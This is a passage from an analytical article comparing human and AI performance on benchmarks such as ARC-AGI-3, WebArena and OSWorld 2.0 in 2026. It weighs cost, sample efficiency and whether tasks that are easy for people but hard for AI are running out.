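In late 2026, few benchmarks with a human score still show people ahead of the strongest models. The clearest human lead is in cost, since people finish ARC-AGI-3 games for less than GPT-6 Astra did in its 99.9% run in September 2026. The hidden games are harder for people than the public ones, but even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each finished game would cost about $133, compared with Astra's $342. People would lose this advantage only if they finished fewer than about 4% of their attempts. Falling prices could close the gap quickly, and the gap doesn't show that the model lacks an ability.

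People also lead on WebArena, with 78.2% against 74.3% in July 2026, but that agent didn't use one of the strongest models.

Long everyday computer tasks are a more plausible human strength, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026. But without a human score, there is no proof that people do better. The students' results on the original OSWorld suggest that people who had never used the programs might do worse.

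Reading clock faces and judging how objects fit together in space are other common examples of things people do better than models. Scores from 2025 are too old to confirm that this is still true, so both skills need new tests.

People may also need far less practice than machines. Benchmark makers could test this by giving people and untrained systems the same small set of practice puzzles. Commercial models wouldn't be a fair comparison because they have already practiced, but small models trained from scratch would be. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

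### Running out, or harder to find

This record may mean that tasks which are easy for people and hard for AI are running out. ARC-AGI-3 supports this reading, because its designers expected the human lead in action efficiency to last, and it was gone within six months. The foundation has also chosen invention as its next target, which it would have less reason to do if simpler gaps were easy to find.

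The other reading is that tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI still exist but take more work to find. In March 2026, The Decoder described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, yet the best model scored 0.5% on the newly released ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains only part of that gap.

All the benchmarks here also run on a screen and need a result that a program can check. People find many other things easy, such as packing a car boot or noticing that a friend is upset, but most of these are hard to turn into a test with a definite answer. Benchmark designers could therefore run out of convenient questions long before models match people at everything people find easy.

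Benchmark makers could help settle the question by reporting how often their searches for new tasks fail. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people to get the 135 in ARC-AGI-3. For ARC-AGI-4, it could report how many candidate tasks people solved easily and what share of those the best models failed, using the same method each year. If that share fell towards zero across many kinds of task, it would be good evidence that the gaps were running out. A finished benchmark can't provide this evidence, because its makers have removed the tasks that models could do.
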